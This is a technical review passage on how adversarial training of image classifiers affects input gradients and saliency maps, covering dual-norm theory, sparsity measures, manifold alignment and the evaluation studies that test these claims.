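An l2 budget limits only the length of δ. The dot product w · δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best attack points directly away from w. It lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights.

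For any norm, an attacker limited to perturbations of size ε can lower the score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights w, which is the largest value of w · δ over all δ of size 1 in the original norm. Both results follow from this rule because the dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore amounts to ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ or ε‖w‖₂ subtracted from every correct score. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss under an l-infinity attack is:

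log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

Statisticians often add an l1 penalty to a loss because it pushes many weights to exactly zero. Here the l1 norm is inside the loss, which makes it milder. Once the classifier is confident enough to withstand the attack, the loss is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears, whereas an added penalty remains. When Goodfellow and colleagues added an l1 penalty to the first layer of a digit network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network's error on its training images stayed above 5%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 gave good results on the same task.

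### One strong feature or a hundred weak ones

The choice of norm matters most when a classifier can rely on either a few strong features or many weak ones. For example, images of the positive class might have one strong feature that averages 1 and 100 weak features that average 0.1 each. One classifier could have a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the rest, while another has a weight of 0.1 on each weak feature and 0 on the strong one. Both give the average positive image a score of 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

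| | One strong feature | 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Score before any attack | 1 | 1 |
| l1 norm of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| l2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Score after an l-infinity attack of 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Score after an l2 attack of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Typical shift when each feature moves 0.2 up or down at random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The l-infinity attack moves every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 and reverses the prediction. The l2 attack must spread its budget across the weak features, so it moves each by only 0.02. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore favours the sparse map, while training against l2 attacks or on random noise does not favour either map.

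The example is a simplified version of a model by Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, the features also vary from image to image. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each weak feature is a Gaussian random number with a small mean and a standard deviation of 1. With 900 weak features of mean 0.1, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time, so using them helps in standard training. An l-infinity attack of size 0.2 cuts this classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%, while an l2 attack of the same size cuts it only to 99.7%.

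Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier in this model faces the trade-off when l-infinity attacks are at least twice the weak features' mean. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. They also prove that adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of exactly zero, which leaves 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, so under attack the feature lowers the average score. A feature is worth using only if its average link with the label is larger than the change an attacker can make to it.

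Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same threshold in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, accuracy under attack rose from 13.7% to 76.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. The paper lists the l1 norm of the weights as falling from 41.08 to 13.69, but the second figure is doubtful because it also appears in the same table as the standard classifier's accuracy under attack. The table has at least one definite error. It lists the adversarially trained classifier's test accuracy as higher under attack (74.65%) than on clean images (70.05%), which is impossible because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

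They then trained a classifier in the standard way on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. So for this small linear problem, concentrating the weights on strong features was enough to make the classifier robust without any perturbed images.

### From linear classifiers to networks

A network's gradient varies from image to image, but over a small enough change the network behaves almost linearly. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this to extend the rule. To a first approximation, an attack with budget ε raises the loss L by ε times the dual norm of its input gradient. If half the training images are clean and half are perturbed, as in the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the training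 loss is approximately:

L(x) + (ε/2) × ‖∇L(x)‖_*

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. Adversarial training thus implicitly penalises large input gradients. Training on Gaussian noise has a similar but weaker effect. Noise with standard deviation σ changes a linear score with weights w by an amount with mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖₂², so it penalises the squared l2 norm of the gradient and does not specifically favour sparse gradients.

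In experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with larger average gradients were consistently more vulnerable, and that penalising the gradient directly gave some protection even against attacks with many steps. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, networks with an l1 penalty on the gradient tended to resist l-infinity attacks better than networks with an l2 penalty, as the dual-norm rule predicts.

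The approximation holds only for small changes, and it can fail badly for networks with masked gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found a wide gap between gradient norms on training and test images. They suggest that networks may return to the large gradients they had before training when inputs are far from the training data.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove a related result for deep networks in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They consider training that, like TRADES, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, but measures that difference with a norm. They prove that this is equivalent to penalising the operator norm around each training image, which is the largest change in the outputs per unit of change in the input.

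These results explain why gradients become smaller and, under l-infinity attacks, sparser, but not why the remaining gradient should look like a bird or a dog.

### Alignment between the image and its gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a fact about linear classifiers with no constant term. The boundary between the two answers is the set of images with a score of zero, and the l2 distance from an image x to this boundary is:

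|w · x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. For an image of a given brightness, it is largest when the gradient is a copy of the image.

An image with two pixels, 3 and 4, has length 5. If w points in the direction (3, 4), the boundary is 5 away, the largest distance possible. If w points in the direction (0, 1), the distance is 4. If w points in the direction (4, −3), the image lies on the boundary and the slightest change can alter the answer. In this setting, being robust at an image means having a gradient that resembles it. A network's gradient can resemble each image because it varies from one image to the next, whereas a linear classifier has the same gradient for all of them.

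A constant term is enough to break the equality. With w = (0, 1) and b = −3, the score of the same image is 4 − 3 = 1, so the boundary is only 1 away, but the alignment is still 4. Deep networks have many such constants, called biases. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Etmann and colleagues prove the following limit:

distance ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the gap between the top category's score and its closest rival's, and β is the part of that gap that comes from the biases. The distance is calculated as if the network were linear around the image, and it was close to the distance that real attacks found. An ordinary saliency map shows the gradient of the top score instead of the gap, which adds another error term. If the error terms are small, a robust network must have high alignment, but high alignment doesn't guarantee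 that a network is robust.

To test the connection, they trained networks of varying robustness by directly penalizing the squared input gradient instead of using adversarial training. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 at seven penalty strengths, and median alignment rose with the median distance to an adversarial example. On handwritten digits, alignment also rose, then levelled off.

Within a single network, alignment and distance were closely correlated across digit images but had no visible correlation across ImageNet photographs. Etmann and colleagues think that the penalty makes ImageNet networks more linear, which strengthens the connection on average. In support of this, the part of the score gap that comes from the pixels, rather than the biases, grew from about 40% of the gap to almost 100% as robustness increased. But if resemblance to the image were itself what protected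 a network, it should also help predict which photographs are harder to attack, and on ImageNet it showed no sign of doing so.

### A total-variation account of sparse maps

Lunk and colleagues set out to explain sparsity in networks that are not linear. They rewrite adversarial training for two categories, labelled 0 and 1, as the sum of an ordinary loss and a second term, called a total variation, which measures how far an attacker can push the output f in the wrong direction. For an image with label 0, this is:

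(highest output within the budget − output on the clean image) / ε

For label 1, it is the drop to the lowest output within the budget, again divided by ε. Suppose an image with label 0 has an output of 0.2 and an attacker can raise it to 0.5. If the loss is the distance between output and label, the loss under attack is 0.5, which is the clean loss of 0.2 plus the attacker's 0.3. For this loss the two forms of training are identical. For cross-entropy, the usual choice, they are not, so the theory covers a variant of standard adversarial training. Its objective is:

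average loss + ε × total variation + λ × weight decay

Weight decay penalises the squared weights of the network. The main theorem describes what happens as the training set and the network grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, approach a classifier that has the lowest possible loss on the whole population of images and, among all classifiers with that loss, minimises:

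F(f) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖_* dμ(x) + α[f]_B

The integral is the dual norm of the input gradient, averaged over the data. The complexity term [f]_B, the Barron semi-norm, is roughly the smallest weight-decay penalty among two-layer networks of any width that compute f. The constant α is the limit of λ/ε. For l-infinity attacks the dual norm is l1, and for a linear classifier the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a kind of penalty known to produce sparse weights.

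The theorem needs strong assumptions: the network has two layers, the budget shrinks to zero, and weight decay shrinks at the same rate. The data must also have some probability everywhere in the input space, but photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Convergence may also be slow. With the paper's example rates, ε = λ = n^(−1/3) for n training images, one quantity that must approach zero is still about 5 at a million images.

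Another difficulty is that F matters only when classifiers tie for the lowest loss. With cross-entropy loss and data throughout the input space, there are no ties, because the best output at each point is the true log-odds of the two labels. The limit is therefore the same whichever norm constrains the attacker. If the loss is the distance between output and label, ties occur only where both labels are equally likely.

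Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional example with such a region, a central square in which labels are assigned by coin flip. Standard training drew a jagged boundary through the square. Training against l2 attacks gave a roughly diagonal boundary, and training against l-infinity attacks gave one with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry. The theorem accounts for the diagonal, since the boundary has to join two opposite corners and a straight line is the shortest route. It accounts less well for the parallel stretches. With the l1 norm, the gradient term for a square of side 1 is √2 × √2 = 2 along the diagonal and 1 + 1 = 2 along two sides, so parallel stretches are possible but not required.

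The dual-norm rule is probably the better guide for real networks trained with ordinary perturbation budgets, because at those budgets the l1 penalty trades off against accuracy throughout training, rather than only selecting among equally accurate solutions.

### Sparsity under l-infinity and l2 training

The experiments of Lunk and colleagues are more informative than the theorem about networks people use. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several l-infinity budgets and also examined published ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. In both cases, larger budgets went with a smaller l1 norm of the gradient and with more gradient entries below a fixed threshold. Entries also fall below a threshold if the whole gradient shrinks, so they added Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size. For a gradient g with d entries, it is:

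(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. If only the features in use are counted, the 100 equal weights in the worked example would score 0, and a single weight among 100 entries would score 1. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the l-infinity budget.

The closest match to the theory is a set of two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the total-variation objective. The increase is clear, but the maps are not strictly sparse. A list of 3,072 random Gaussian numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, scores about 0.21. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero in the ImageNet models too, although most were close to zero.

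Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 against l2 attacks. This changed robust accuracy and the l1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity hardly changed, falling slightly at larger budgets. The result fits the dual-norm rule well. It also shows that sparsity cannot explain robustness in general, because a network can become more robust without its saliency maps becoming sparser.

A sparse, structured map does not always show evidence for the network's answer. Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the wrong categories "goldfish" and "tennis ball". These maps, too, were sparser and more structured after adversarial training than after standard training.

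### Directions on and off the image manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for gradients that look like objects. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Those that look like photographs form a manifold, a thin, curved surface in the space of all images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a bird's head slightly, stay on this surface, but most lead off it to images that no camera would produce.

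Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. If these parts have lengths 3 and 4, then 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length is off the surface. If training cuts the second length to 1, that share falls to 1/10, or 10%. They call a network off-manifold robust if random input changes off the surface affect its output much less than random changes in general. Their first theorem shows that, for very small changes, a network has this property exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. The proof is short because a small change affects the output only through the gradient. The theorem therefore describes one property in two ways and does not explain why training should produce it.

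Their explanation of the cause is an argument about costs. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of a penalty on each part:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f along the surface‖² + λ‖∇f off the surface‖²

A network has to respond to changes along the surface to tell birds from dogs, so reducing that part of the gradient lowers accuracy. It can reduce the off-surface part without losing accuracy, because no training image requires it to respond to changes off the surface. Training should therefore remove the off-surface part first. Once that part is gone, any further gain in robustness should lower accuracy.

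They found this pattern with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To estimate the directions along the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As robust training got stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

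Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with a diffusion model's estimate of which pixel changes would make an image more typical of real images. The similarity was highest at intermediate strengths, where networks were accurate and off-manifold robust, and lower at both extremes. The researchers call the three ranges weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with perfect knowledge of the data. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, very strong adversarial training also reduced both accuracy and similarity.

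A second theorem divides an image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the category, and a distractor, the pixels that carry none. The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier is zero on the distractor. If backgrounds were unrelated to categories, an ideal saliency map would therefore mark only the object. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many varied categories the background often does carry information, and then even an ideal classifier's map would include it. The theorem gives no general reason to expect robust networks to ignore backgrounds, because a background that predicts the label in the training set counts as signal.

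One test of this idea used images of handwritten digits with an added letter "A" that had no connection with the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. But their account covers more kinds of training than the l1 explanation does. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they used l2 attacks for adversarial training, and they found the same pattern with gradient penalties and with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over copies of the image with Gaussian noise. Gradients can therefore come to resemble objects without the pressure towards sparse maps that l-infinity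 attacks create.

### Self-attention in a two-layer transformer

These theories describe gradients, so a vision transformer's self-attention maps need a separate analysis. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a transformer small enough to prove results about, with one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each artificial image has M patches. One patch contains a signal, one of two perpendicular vectors depending on the label, and the others contain only random noise. The attacker may change each patch by an l2 distance of up to τ.

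What the network learns depends on how τ compares with the length of the signal vector, ‖μ‖:

- **Small budgets**, up to roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width. The perturbations barely affect the attention weights, and training proceeds much as it does on clean images. The network learns to draw on the signal patch.
- **Moderate budgets**, up to roughly ‖μ‖. The perturbations cancel the differences between signal and noise that attention would learn from. Every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M, and the transformer behaves like a linear classifier. It can still reach low error under attack, but needs about M times as many training steps and a stronger signal relative to the noise.
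- **Large budgets**, of ‖μ‖ or more. The attacker can erase the signal completely, and no classifier can have an error rate below 25% under attack.

The theory therefore predicts that adversarial training makes self-attention focus on the object about as much as standard training does, or less. With moderate budgets, the network is robust even though its attention map is almost flat. Its saliency map would be flat too, because a classifier that averages all patches equally has the same gradient at each of them. Deleting the signal patch would still ruin the prediction, so only a behavioural test would show which patch mattered.

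Zhang, Ding and colleagues checked the predictions by tracking attention entropy on artificial images with two patches. Entropy is 0.69 when the attention weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. With a budget of 0.02 times the signal length, entropy fell to nearly zero as attention concentrated on the signal patch. With a budget of 0.1, entropy stayed high, although the training loss still approached zero. With a budget of 0.5, the loss did not fall.

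These results match the predicted order of the three outcomes, but not their exact limits. The theorems do not specify the constants in the limits for small and moderate budgets, so they cannot predict the budget at which a real network would change from one kind of behaviour to another. The failure at 0.5 also happened well below the budget of 1 at which the theorem rules out success. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also trained only the last attention layer of a full-size pretrained vision transformer on digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They report this network's accuracy but not its attention entropy, so the prediction that moderate budgets flatten attention has been tested only on artificial images.

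## Measurements of saliency maps

If the theory is right, training against l-infinity attacks should concentrate the input gradient on fewer pixels. Several groups have tested this on real networks, and most found that it does. It is less clear whether the sparser maps are also more accurate at marking the pixels the network uses.

### The Gini index

The usual measure of sparsity in this work is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. To calculate it, take the absolute value of every entry in the map and sort the d values from smallest to largest. With v₍ₖ₎ as the k-th value in this order, the index is:

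G = 1 − 2 × Σ [v₍ₖ₎ / (sum of all values)] × [(d − k + 0.5) / d]

Suppose a map has four pixels with values 1, 1, 2 and 6. Their shares of the total are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the factors in the second bracket are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products add up to 0.3, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Four equal values give an index of 0. If only one pixel is above zero, the index is 0.75, the highest possible for four pixels. For d pixels, the maximum is 1 − 1/d, which is very close to 1 for a real image.

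Like Hoyer sparsity, the index ignores the overall size of the gradient. It also ignores position, so the four values above give 0.4 in any order, and a map whose bright pixels all lie on a bird can have the same index as one whose bright pixels are scattered over the sky. The index is above zero even for pure noise. A long list of Gaussian random numbers has an index of about 0.41, which is a useful baseline for the results below.

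### Early results with Integrated Gradients

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, compared adversarial training with a more familiar way to get sparse models, an l1 penalty on the network's weights. Their main saliency method was Integrated Gradients, not plain gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the Gini index of these maps, and by how many points it lowered clean accuracy.

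| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased sparsity more and reduced accuracy less. The loss of accuracy was small because the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual benchmark budget.

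The weight penalty did much better on two non-image datasets, where the models were linear classifiers. On the mushroom dataset, both methods raised the index by 0.06. On spam email, adversarial training raised it by 0.17 and the penalty by 0.15. A linear classifier's weights are its saliency map, but the image results suggest that weights and maps are not linked this way in deeper networks, and that adversarial training makes their maps sparse by some means other than removing weights.

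Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for a one-layer network, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty is the largest total attribution that Integrated Gradients can assign to a change to the input within the perturbation budget. This gives some reason to expect steadier maps from adversarial training, at least in very simple networks.

### Sparsity and stability on three datasets

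Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both properties for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. On each dataset they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing step inside the network. They averaged the map measurements over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. These are the results for plain gradients:

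| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
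| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10, the index rose from 0.49, not far above the level of random noise, to 0.68. On ImageNette it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The training also differed, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the larger photographs alone. The stated budget was 1/255 for ImageNette and 0.1, or about 25/255, for the other two datasets. Lunk and colleagues found that sparsity grows with the l-infinity budget on ImageNet too, so the smaller budget is a likely reason. The ImageNette network was also barely robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack.

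The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is doubtful. TRADES reaches about 53% robust accuracy at 8/255, so 54.3% for this network at three times that budget would be remarkable. The test attack may have been weaker than the training attack, or the 0.1 may refer to rescaled pixel values. The uncertainty doesn't affect the measured Gini indices, but it makes them hard to compare with results at a known budget.

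Bhusal and colleagues tested how stable saliency maps are when the input changes. They added Gaussian noise that did not change the prediction, then compared the maps of the clean and noisy images using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. On all three datasets, the maps of standard networks deteriorated fastest, and adversarial training made the maps more stable.

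Output-side stability got worse. The measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map φ with the change in the network's class scores z:

largest value of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here x′ is any nearby image with the same predicted category, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. A high result means the map can change a lot while the scores barely change. Bhusal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable relative to the output.

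The formula itself may produce some of this trade-off. Suppose a small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 50% and its scores by 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. In an adversarially trained network, the same change might alter the map by 20% and the scores by 0.05, a ratio of 4. The second map changes less but gets a worse result, because adversarial training has reduced the change in the scores by a larger factor. The formula also puts sparse maps at a disadvantage because they have many entries close to zero. It divides the change in each entry by the entry's original value, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2.

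### Feature-map smoothing and the study with 65 participants

The smoothing step is based on an analysis of a one-layer network f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. Its gradient is H′(w · x) × w, so the map changes only as fast as the slope of H does:

change in the map ≤ (largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

A network with low curvature should therefore have stable maps. To reduce curvature in a deep network, Bhusal and colleagues blur the grids of features from an early layer with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter. A small learned layer then mixes the blurred grids, and the network adds the result to the original features, so it loses no detail.

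The smoothed networks keep nearly all of the gain in sparsity, and their maps are steadier under input noise. The effect on output-side stability is clear on Fashion-MNIST but tiny on CIFAR-10, where the figure falls from 2.55 to 2.54. Gaussian smoothing does not bring plain gradients back to the level of the standard network on any dataset. Other filters sometimes do better. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter brings the figure for plain gradients to 10.01, which is better than standard training, but makes the figure for Integrated Gradients worse than adversarial training alone (11.94 against 9.19). The paper also gives two values, 4.36 and 4.16, for Integrated Gradients with Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10, a difference larger than many of the effects it reports.

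In the human study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision looked at plain gradient maps for 20 images. They saw a map from each of the three networks without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
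|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants often called the standard maps too noisy and the adversarial maps sharper but incomplete. These ratings show which maps people like. The study can't show that participants understood the network better, because it did not ask them to predict what the network would do. If a map is misleading, trusting it would be a drawback.

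Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps' accuracy separately by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest, replacing them with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, and measuring how far the network's output fell. A larger fall means that the network depends more on those pixels. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised the score only from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.22 to 0.21 even though the Gini index rose by 0.20, so a large gain in sparsity can come with little or no gain in accuracy. Integrated Gradients gained more on CIFAR-10 (from 0.42 to 0.49) and ImageNette (from 0.33 to 0.40).

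### Gradients that point towards other images

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured how far attacked images lie from the image manifold. They trained an autoencoder and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction, since anything the autoencoder cannot reconstruct counts as off the manifold. They attacked classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 with large l2 perturbations.

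On all three datasets, attacks on adversarially trained classifiers produced images closer to the manifold than attacks on standard classifiers did, and larger training budgets reduced the distance further. Because the attack follows the loss gradient, Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training confines the gradient to the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. The smoothness of the attacks' changes may explain part of the result. Autoencoders rebuild broad changes more easily than fine noise, and Yin and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks consist mostly of broad changes.

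Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because adversarial training changes the boundary between categories. If two categories form long, thin clouds of points, a standard classifier can separate them with a boundary tilted along the thin direction. The shortest way across that boundary leads out of both clouds into empty space. A tilted boundary passes too close to the points, so adversarial training straightens it, and the shortest way across then leads from one cloud towards the other. A two-dimensional experiment showed this pattern, but Kim and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture.

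They also tested whether training against attacks made the gradients more informative. In one test they blanked out the CIFAR-10 pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. In the other they blanked out the pixels with the smallest gradients, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the map is good. They repeated both tests with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed and compared the results with removing pixels at random. Maps from classifiers trained against stronger attacks mostly scored better on both tests, but the plain gradient after l2 training did not improve on the second.

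The scores almost always rose as clean accuracy fell, so classifiers that were less accurate on clean images tended to have better maps. The maps also varied with the norm used in training. Gradients after l2 training were smooth and slightly better at finding important pixels, while gradients after l-infinity training were sparse, broken up and clearly better at finding unimportant ones. This suggests that sparsity alone does not make a map informative, because the sparser l-infinity gradients did better on only one of the two tests.

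### Skin-cancer images

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis in photographs of skin lesions, using 800 training images of each. After l2 adversarial training, the saliency maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. For a melanoma, Integrated Gradients highlighted areas of varied colour, a common sign of the disease.

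Margeloiu and colleagues' evidence is a set of saliency maps that they judged by eye. They considered the available numerical tests unsuitable because those tests alter the image, and adversarial training changes how a network responds to alterations. The perturbation budget strongly affected the maps, and noise began to return at the largest budget shown.

Some maps highlighted hairs or dark regions of the photograph instead of the lesion. These maps could be wrong, or the network could be using hairs to make a diagnosis. Looking at the map cannot settle which is true, but covering the hairs and running the network again would test this more directly.

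### Gaussian noise in place of attacks

If gradients come to look like objects only because adversarial training uses the gradient, training with random noise should not have the same effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tested this with a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and used for randomised smoothing.

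Averaging the outputs over noisy copies makes this more than ordinary corruption training, because it provides a guarantee. If the average probability is p₁ for the top category and p₂ for the runner-up, no l2 perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the answer:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, but the underlying network may still be easy to fool.

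Kaur and colleagues altered photographs over 300 gradient steps to raise the score of another category, limiting the l2 change to 40. As Tsipras and colleagues had found, a standard network gave only a grainy version of the original. The smoothed network produced recognisable features of the new category, much as an adversarially trained one did. With more smoothing noise, these features tended to form one coherent object instead of being scattered over the picture. Smoothed classifiers whose underlying network was adversarially trained produced pictures of about the same quality.

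So gradients can look meaningful without attacks during training, but this experiment doesn't show that noise training alone is enough. At each step, the experimenters averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. Researchers use the same kind of averaging, called SmoothGrad, to clean up the maps of ordinary networks. With one copy per step, the pictures were only slightly less developed; one terrier, for example, had fewer ears. But adding new noise at each of the 300 steps also averages over noise in effect. The experiment did not measure sparsity, and there is no theoretical reason to expect Gaussian noise to increase it.

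### Sanity checks

Judging saliency maps by eye is risky because a map can look right without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can memorise but not generalise from. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

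Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of the network. This is a reason for caution about Integrated Gradients maps of melanoma and of digits, where a black background gets a value of zero from any network if the baseline is also black.

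Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the first test also depends on the images. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed it on tasks designed so that each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label.

### Marked pixels and used pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested directly whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful. They made two versions of a dataset, one keeping only the top k% of pixels in each image and one keeping only the bottom k%, with everything else set to zero. They then trained a new network on each version and compared their accuracy:

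DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random map scores zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad ImageNet categories, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Simple standard networks did better on photographs of house numbers and no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, with both l2 and l-infinity attacks, and larger budgets gave higher scores.

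This is the best evidence that adversarial training makes maps more accurate as well as cleaner. However, like the tests by Kim and colleagues, it trains a new network. It therefore shows which pixels contain information about the category, but the original network may have used other pixels. The pattern of blank pixels can also reveal the category, for example when the removed pixels form the outline of a bird.

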